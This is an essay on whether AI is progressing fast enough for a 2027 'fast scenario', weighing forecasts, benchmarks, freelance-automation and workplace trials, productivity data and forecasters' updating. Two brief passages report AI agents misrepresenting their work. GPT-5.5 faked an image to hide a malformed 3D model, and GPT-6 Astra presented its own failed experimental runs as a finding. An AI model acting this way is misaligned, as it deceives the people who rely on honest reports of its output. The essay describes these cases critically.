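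AI's progress in mathematics also continued to surprise forecasters. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions, was about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040. In the summer of 2026, the best forecasters, human and AI, still put the chance of a solution that year at 5% (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the Millennium problems (Live Science, September 2026,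 *Why would you ruin your career?*).

Todd found the same error on other questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. AI company leaders were the main group that expected progress slightly too soon. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or economic output.

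Many of the missed forecasts come from one mistake, so a long list of them is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026, when she forecast a 24-hour time horizon. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, and she added only a little in case the recent trend was real. Within six weeks she found her forecast much too conservative. The same misjudgment produced another miss on each new benchmark. Todd corrected it by the end of 2025 and reports better results since.

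None of this tests the more distinctive part of the fast scenario, the feedback loop. Forecasters who underestimated steady exponential growth may or may not underestimate the feedback loop too.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has a longer record. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits (48%), 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Giving half credit for the partly right ones raises the score to 57%. The predictions are self-graded and have no probabilities attached, so we can't tell from the record whether they were overconfident. Many of the misses came true after their deadline, such as a 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year.

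Their results also vary by subject. In the editions from 2018 to 2024, predictions about industry scored 75% and those about research 63%, but those about geopolitics and investment scored only 38% each. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar pattern in an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed. The State of AI Report's policy predictions are an exception to this pattern at 67%, though there were only six. These results give readers of AI 2027 some reason to trust its account of the technology more than its account of governments.

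### What forecasters expect now

Few surveys ask about the fast scenario directly. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) asked about a more than threefold acceleration, but only assuming that AI had already matched top human researchers. Most other surveys ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and the answers depend heavily on how that level is defined.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey held from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave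 a 25% chance that this happens by 2039 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050.

Together these answers imply a chance of about 0.8 × 25%, or 20%, by 2039. If that chance is spread evenly over the years until then, it is 2–3% by the end of 2027. However, the panel's short-term forecasts were soon out of date. Experts expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey had closed.

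The same institute also asked its experts what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of events, and their answer was 23%. Some readers took this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

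Other groups give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AGI forecasts on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, had moved from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025, or about 2030. A median of 2030 is consistent with many different probabilities for 2027. The review also reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart, yet their date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording a question can shift answers by ten to 15 years. Too few forecasts of this kind have come due to check their reliability.

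| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039 |
| Metaculus users, as of early 2026 | AGI, by the site's criteria | Around 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 10, 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Likely |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 10, 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028 | 35–65% |
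| Mowshowitz, November 18, 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |

Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose dates are the earliest in the group, had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The group also tried several simple extrapolations, including a straight-line projection of AI's research taste, which gives a date in 2027, and a projection of the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, which gives mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

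These November forecasts are not base rates. METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 35–65%, so anyone who starts from that estimate and raises it because of the report counts the same evidence twice.

### How much the choice matters

The table below shows how strong the evidence must be to bring an observer from each starting point to even odds.

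| Reference class | Event within about two years | Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past technologies | Large, robust jump | 0.2% | About 500 |
| Expert panel's dates, spread evenly | AGI by the end of 2027 | 2–3% | About 40 |
| METR's trend, six steady years | Upward break | 12% | About 7.5 |
| METR's trend, with a break in 2024 | Upward break | 21% | About 4 |

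The probabilities are for four different events, so they can't be averaged. But the table helps to explain why people read the same release differently. Claude Opus 4.6's result was roughly 1.4 to 3.6 times as likely under a four-month doubling time as under a seven-month one. If the ratio is 3.6, an observer who initially gave an upward break a 21% chance would put it close to even odds after one such result, while one who started at 2–3% would still be below 10%.

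The count that includes the 2024 break is the best available starting point for METR's curve because it uses the same technology and measure. But it is based on only a few years of data, and anyone using it for the fast scenario must still lower it to exclude breaks that lead only to a steeper straight line.

### Does a self-improving technology have a reference class?

Defenders of the fast scenario can reject all these comparisons. Earlier technologies, such as ships and superconductors, depended on human inventors, whose numbers grew slowly, whereas each improved AI could add to the research workforce that builds its successor. On this view, the record of technologies without this feedback loop is no guide to AI progress.

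The forecasting record gives the argument some support. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. AI programs now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they too have underestimated AI's progress. Alexander adds that some experts see no anomaly.

Even if the argument is right, it only removes a reason for a low probability and doesn't justify a high one. Recent forecasts failed because forecasters expected AI progress to return to its older, slower trend, not because they lacked comparable cases. The trend since 2024 was a good guide. Models built around the feedback loop have not clearly done better. The most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model assigned a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up that the project now believes has happened.

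Some past trends also sped up as if heading for infinity. Grace describes how the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships grew along a curve that pointed to ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s. About a decade before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its cargo holds, and some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. This is only one case, and a loose analogy for AI because warships did not improve themselves, but nothing in the curve showed the limit ahead.

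The better reply is to divide the forecast into steps and look for evidence on each. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's acceleration is evidence that AI is automating AI research. But people who expect superintelligence late usually doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because that step may require slow-to-collect data from other fields. METR's report contains no evidence on this step.

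Suppose an observer thinks there is a 45% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 (the numbers here are invented). If there is then an 80% chance that AI better than top experts at nearly everything follows before 2028, the chance of getting both is 36%. If the chance of it following that soon is only 20%, the chance of both falls to 9%. More evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would raise the 45%, but whether the second figure is closer to 80% or 20% depends on how quickly such an AI could master work outside AI research.

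## Do benchmark gains show up in paid work and the economy?

The strongest argument against a fast scenario is that AI will spread slowly. People who expect this can accept every benchmark result and still doubt that work and the economy are about to change quickly.

### Why adoption could set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish invention, which produces methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion is the slower process in which people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. A new model belongs to the invention stage. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing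 a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions, organisations and regulators to limit how quickly AI spreads. In fields where mistakes have serious consequences, they think adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. They also argue that benchmarks have poor "construct validity", meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. For instance, an AI that passes a law exam may still be unable to find out what a confused client needs. AI could still matter a great deal on this view, since *AI as Normal Technology* also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

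Some enthusiasts agree that jobs include parts that benchmarks don't measure. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and adds that this definition leaves out most actual jobs because using a computer is only one part of them.

Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), calls this strange and suggests that readers who were persuaded by GPT-5 may have misunderstood the thesis. If adoption sets the pace of AI's impact, the strength of a new model is poor evidence for or against their view. The guide also concedes that their worldview can look "almost tautological", and it is hard to test a view if no release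 can count against it.

*AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's impact may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI a normal technology, continuous with earlier inventions. It still says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index to test whether progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning carries over to paid work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* says the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and cost about $580.

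The AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to complete the whole project. Human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where the judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

| Agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
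| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A 16-fold rise in 13 months is strong evidence that AI is improving at more than tests. But part of the rise comes from giving the agents a better setup. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that each agent in its tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI criticised the work until it judged the work good enough or the money ran out.

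Human judging matters a great deal here. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an automated judge on older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human judges' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom when its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at using the software needed to do that.

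The index also undermines the use of time horizons as a general measure of AI's usefulness. Models fail more often on METR's software tasks as the tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. The models couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. An architect therefore can't use a week-long time horizon in software to predict which of her own week-long projects AI could do.

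A rough calculation shows how a higher automation rate could change what clients do. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer for $580 only if the AI fails. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, the client saves an average of $92 per project on freelancers. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project, so trying AI first would lose money if each attempt used the full amount. At Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3%, the average saving is $240. If each attempt again cost $150, the client would have $90 left to pay for checking the work, enough for about four hours at the freelancers' average rate.

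Adoption could therefore go from negligible to worthwhile between one success rate and the next, even if regulation and habits don't change. But the calculation assumes, as the index does, that the client already has a complete brief and all the files. In many jobs, working out what the client wants is a large part of the work.

### A research group tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which is closer to the research that a fast scenario requires. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the first attempt, in which one employee gave AI agents three tasks, mostly from his own work, that he expected to be hard for them. The agents failed all three.

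In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test.

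*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November. None met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on the ECI. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are at a particular workplace.

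An average of 82% does not mean that AI can do 82% of the job. If a task has ten requirements, the AI has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, and the work is unusable unless it meets all ten, only about 14% of attempts would be usable.

| Average share of requirements met | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same pieces of work, so the chance of a perfect result is higher than this. But the table shows why usefulness can lag behind test scores for a long time and then catch up quickly. The same effect could explain much of the rise in the Remote Labor Index. On these assumptions, an automation rate of 2.5% corresponds to meeting about 69% of the requirements, and 41.3% to about 92%. The share of requirements met would then need to rise by only a third to produce a 16-fold rise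 in acceptable projects, so the index's steep rise is weak evidence that progress is accelerating.

Epoch AI's results also have limits. A model that could complete one in five such tasks to Epoch AI's satisfaction would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task that AI masters, the remaining tasks will always make AI look incapable. The trial also measured whether AI working alone could replace an employee, whereas most people use AI as an assistant and correct its mistakes.

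Whether AI's work is good enough also depends on the standard it has to meet. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) reports that in an MIT study of workplace tasks, AI's work was mostly "minimally sufficient". Work of that quality may be good enough for an internal memo, but not for a research group's publications.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

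AI scores best on programming, which is also the first kind of work that the fast scenario expects it to automate. Yet METR's first randomized trial found that AI slowed programmers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on mature software projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, which at the time mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

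The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI than without it.

The result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. METR's confidence interval for the added time ran from 2% to 39%, and the developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little to their knowledge. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is the more lasting lesson, because many claims about AI's effect on work still rely on users' own reports.

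METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results, tasks done with AI took the original developers 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

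Selection of this kind can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on seven of them and by 90% on the other three, so the total falls from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people for reasons unrelated to AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Developers could therefore partly tell where AI would help, which supports METR's suspicion that they withheld the tasks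 AI would have sped up most.

AI can speed up work much more than it raises the work's value. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth the effort, such as building an interactive display of their data. Finishing such a task in an hour instead of three days counts as a large time saving but may add little value.

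Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

### Revenue and productivity

Company revenue measures what customers pay, so it doesn't depend on self-reports. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. This 12-fold increase is strong evidence that many customers find AI useful. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, but even at the slower rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

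The US economy as a whole shows no comparable change. Output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years, during which AI became far more capable.

These two facts are compatible because AI revenue is still small compared with the economy. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $107 billion a year at their third-quarter rates. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so even if all their customers were American, that revenue would equal only about 0.35% of national output. If each dollar spent on AI produced three dollars of extra output, the total gain would be about 1%. Spread over two or three years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in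 productivity.

The gains may also be concentrated. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors that can profit most from frontier models, such as software, chip design and finance. If this is right, national averages will be among the last figures to show AI's effect.

AI can also raise economic growth without making anyone more productive. Building a data centre counts towards gross domestic product (GDP) whether or not its AI turns out to be useful. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money goes on imports, which don't count as American output. He puts the gain at about 0.6% when he includes the stock market boom that accompanied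 it. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Furman's estimates therefore mostly measure spending on AI and are weak evidence of what AI can do. A data centre boom supports the fast scenario's forecast of investment, but it would look the same if investors were mistaken about AI.

### Does slow adoption count against the fast scenario?

Defenders of the fast scenario reply that its crucial events happen inside AI companies. Before AI automates AI research, the scenario only requires a few thousand engineers and researchers to use AI well. These people know the technology better than anyone, and they don't have to wait for a regulator's approval or retrain a hospital's staff. Kwa estimated that coding agents had already more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter of 2026.

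On this view, ordinary productivity growth is weak evidence against the fast scenario. Suppose growth had a 90% chance of staying near 2% this year under the fast scenario and a 95% chance under trend continuation. If it did stay near 2%, someone who gave the fast scenario a 20% probability would lower that only to 19%.

| Evidence | Bearing on the fast scenario before AI automates research |
|---|---|
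| METR's trials with programmers | The right kind of work, but the tools are out of date and the second trial is unreliable |
| Epoch AI's research tasks | The closest to the judgment that AI research needs, but there are few of them |
| Anthropic's revenue | Mostly indirect, by paying for computing power |
| Remote Labor Index | Weak, because most of the projects have little in common with AI research |
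| US productivity | Very weak |

The reply is reasonable, but it also weakens some of the evidence for the scenario. If flat productivity can be dismissed because the scenario happens inside AI companies, then a jump in the Remote Labor Index isn't strong evidence for it either. The reply also makes the scenario harder to test, because most of the remaining evidence is inside the companies, which can withhold it, as Anthropic did with parts of METR's report. Outside observers might not be able to tell until very late whether the scenario was on schedule or had stalled.

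Some of the sceptics' arguments also apply inside the companies. Epoch AI's staff should find it easy to hand research over to AI, but the models still failed at designing experiments and interpreting the results. They failed because they lacked a skill that AI research depends on and that benchmarks measure poorly, not because of regulation.

AI companies also depend on adoption elsewhere, because customers and investors pay for their chips. The filing that Fortune describes lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments by Anthropic, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if customers' spending on AI keeps growing rapidly or investors keep expecting it to. If adoption slowed sharply before AI could automate research, the company might not be able to afford the computing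 power that the fast scenario assumes.

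## How can observers avoid reading every release as confirmation?

Someone who believes in the fast scenario can point to Anthropic's twelvefold revenue growth, and someone who doubts it can point to ordinary US productivity growth. Both are true, but people tend to give more weight to the one that suits them. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, trust and remember evidence that fits an existing belief, and to find fault with the rest. It affects honest people too, because finding fault with unwelcome evidence feels like being careful.

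### The death penalty experiment

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave two supposed studies of whether the death penalty deters crime to 48 undergraduates, some of whom supported capital punishment and some of whom opposed it. One study appeared to confirm what the student already believed, and the other appeared to contradict it. Supporters and opponents alike found the study that agreed with them more convincing and its methods better. Judging by the changes they reported in their own views, the two groups were further apart after reading the same mixed evidence.

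Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, search harder for objections, and so judge those arguments weaker. This partly explains why people read new evidence as confirmation. It is less certain that their views become more extreme as a result. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found that people favoured evidence they agreed with, and many said that their views on capital punishment had hardened, but comparing their attitudes before and after showed no polarization. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that polarization happens but is infrequent. An observer who says that a new model has changed her mind may therefore be wrong about whether it did, unless she wrote down a probability beforehand.

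It is reasonable to check some results more carefully than others. An observer with good grounds for expecting horizons to double every seven months should check a result that implies doubling every two months more carefully than one that implies every six. But she would be wrong to then count the results that passed as new evidence for her expectation, because she used it to decide how carefully to check them.

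Explaining away even a few unwelcome releases can shift a forecast noticeably. If four strong releases should each multiply the odds of the fast scenario by 1.5, and four weak ones should each divide them by 1.5, all independently, someone who starts at 20% and counts all eight ends at 20%. From the same starting point, a believer who explains away two of the weak releases ends at 36%, and a sceptic who explains away two of the strong ones ends at 10%.

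Observers can easily explain away a release that contradicts their view. Those who expect fast progress can say that a weak model was a cheap version or that the company is holding back a better one, while sceptics can say that a strong model was trained for the test or was simply bigger. Any of these explanations may be correct, but observers can check whether they would have accepted the same one for the opposite result. For example, some doubted Claude Opus 4.5's long time horizon because METR had so few tasks of one to four hours. The same tasks largely determined GPT-5's time horizon, so anyone who doubted Opus 4.5's high figure for this reason should also have doubted GPT-5's lower one.

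### Was GPT-5 a flop?

Wiblin (2026) writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that GPT-5 was "bang on the existing capabilities trend", but that the public saw it as a massive flop. METR's measurements support the claim about the trend. OpenAI's o3, released about four months before GPT-5, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, the next model should have reached 92 × 2^(4/7), or about 137 minutes, which matches the 2 hours 17 minutes METR measured for GPT-5. At one doubling every four months, it should have reached about three hours, so GPT-5 was slightly behind the faster trend.

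Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024 shocked people because its results were well beyond what they expected. Many then hoped for another shock of that size, so an ordinary step forward looked like failure.

Shortly before GPT-5's release, Greenblatt wrote down his median forecast for its horizon, 2.75 hours, and what would surprise him. He wrote that a horizon above six hours would mean that progress in 2025 had been fast and would probably stay fast. He also warned that a slightly disappointing result would be hard to recognise, because it is difficult to measure the difference between two hours and three.

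After GPT-5's release, Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, meaning he treated the year's evidence as roughly half as likely if early automation was coming as if it wasn't. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. A reader asked whether he was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI might have wanted something that was cheap to run or wouldn't alarm the public. He replied in the discussion on Redwood Research's site that most of the change came from the whole year's evidence and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up.

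His response was right for someone who had considered a large jump plausible, but anyone who had expected the seven-month trend to continue had no reason to change their view.

Greenblatt's next written forecast was too slow, but anyone could see the error because he had given a number. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years. At that rate, the later estimate of 3 hours for GPT-5 would have grown to about 15 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached 40 hours. In 2026, he raised his probability for the end of 2028 to just under 30%.

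The public mood changed faster. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin was then finishing a piece on why experts had become more pessimistic about fast progress, and he now suggests it may be the worst-timed thing he has published. As far as he could tell, nobody had removed any of the supposed obstacles, such as AI's inability to keep learning on the job. More data and computing power had made agents reliable enough to be useful.

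### How the AI 2027 forecasters changed their minds

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often enough to show how individual forecasters respond to evidence. The forecasts are easy to misread because they concern three milestones. In order, these are the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

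| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | The models published with AI 2027 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: agreement with Greenblatt's update. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Events slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
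| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028, was late 2029 | Mid-2030, was early 2032 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Every row except the last gives a median. Both of Kokotajlo's latest forecasts give 2027, but the November one is much bolder because its milestone is harder.

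During 2025 both men moved to later dates. Some delay is natural for a forecast of this kind. If an event is equally likely to happen in any year, the median stays a fixed distance ahead, so nine months without the event push it back by nine months. But between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years. Releases explain only part of this shift. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. It attributed most of the difference to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and said that this had changed the group's views more than new evidence had. Observers who read the later dates as a judgment on the 2025 models were therefore mostly seeing the effect of a change in method.

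The April 2026 move to earlier dates depended much more on releases. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Their reasons were METR's larger set of tasks and the strong results of new models. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

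Using a release this way risks counting the same evidence twice. Opus 4.6's test result had already made the trend steeper, and Kokotajlo then lowered the threshold the trend had to reach because of his impression of the same model. That impression was partly new evidence if it came from using the model for real work, but not if it came from the test result.

In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. They had also begun to assume explicitly that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. Some of them had not assumed this before, so their old and new forecasts do not all rest on the same assumption. Their forecasts also still differed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

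Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him almost the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, which makes the agreement less impressive. The group acknowledged that it might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" in choosing them. Its members tried not to look at the results beforehand, though Lifland had seen those of a simplified version.

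Changing a single input can move the forecast by six months. The simplified version assumes that coding uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20, so uplift minus 1 had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At his five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested three and a half months per doubling, which would move the date to November 2027. He chose the longer figure partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

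The largest change came in November. Kokotajlo had given even odds in August that a SAR would arrive before 2029, but Lifland and colleagues now all thought it likely in 2027. They published five days after METR's report and warned that the modelling might contain errors. One of their methods kept only the model runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the median moved later. The February 2027 median assumes that the speed-up really is 1.7-fold, but METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3-fold.

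### A test for overreaction

Forecasts that move out and then back could reflect changing evidence or an excitable forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that can tell the two apart across many forecasts. It starts from the idea that someone who learns from evidence should, on average, become more certain as her beliefs move. If *p* is the probability she gives to an event, then *p*(1 − *p*) measures her uncertainty. It is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero when she is sure either way. For a rational forecaster:

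expected sum of squared changes in *p* = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

The equality follows from conservation of expected evidence. Suppose her probability is *p* today and will be *q* tomorrow. Because the average of *q* must equal *p*, the average squared change and the average fall in uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*), both equal the average of *q*² minus *p*².

An invented observer's probability for the fast scenario goes from 20% to 10% after a weak release, then to 25% and 50% after two strong ones. Her squared changes are 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.095. Her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), should have fallen by about as much, but it rose by 0.09, from 0.16 to 0.25.

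This doesn't show that she is irrational, because the equality holds only on average. Suppose a rational forecaster at 20% is about to read a report that has a one-in-four chance of raising her estimate to 50% and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 10%.

| Outcome | Chance | Squared change | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 50% | 25% | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Falls to 10% | 75% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
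| Average | | 0.03 | 0.03 |

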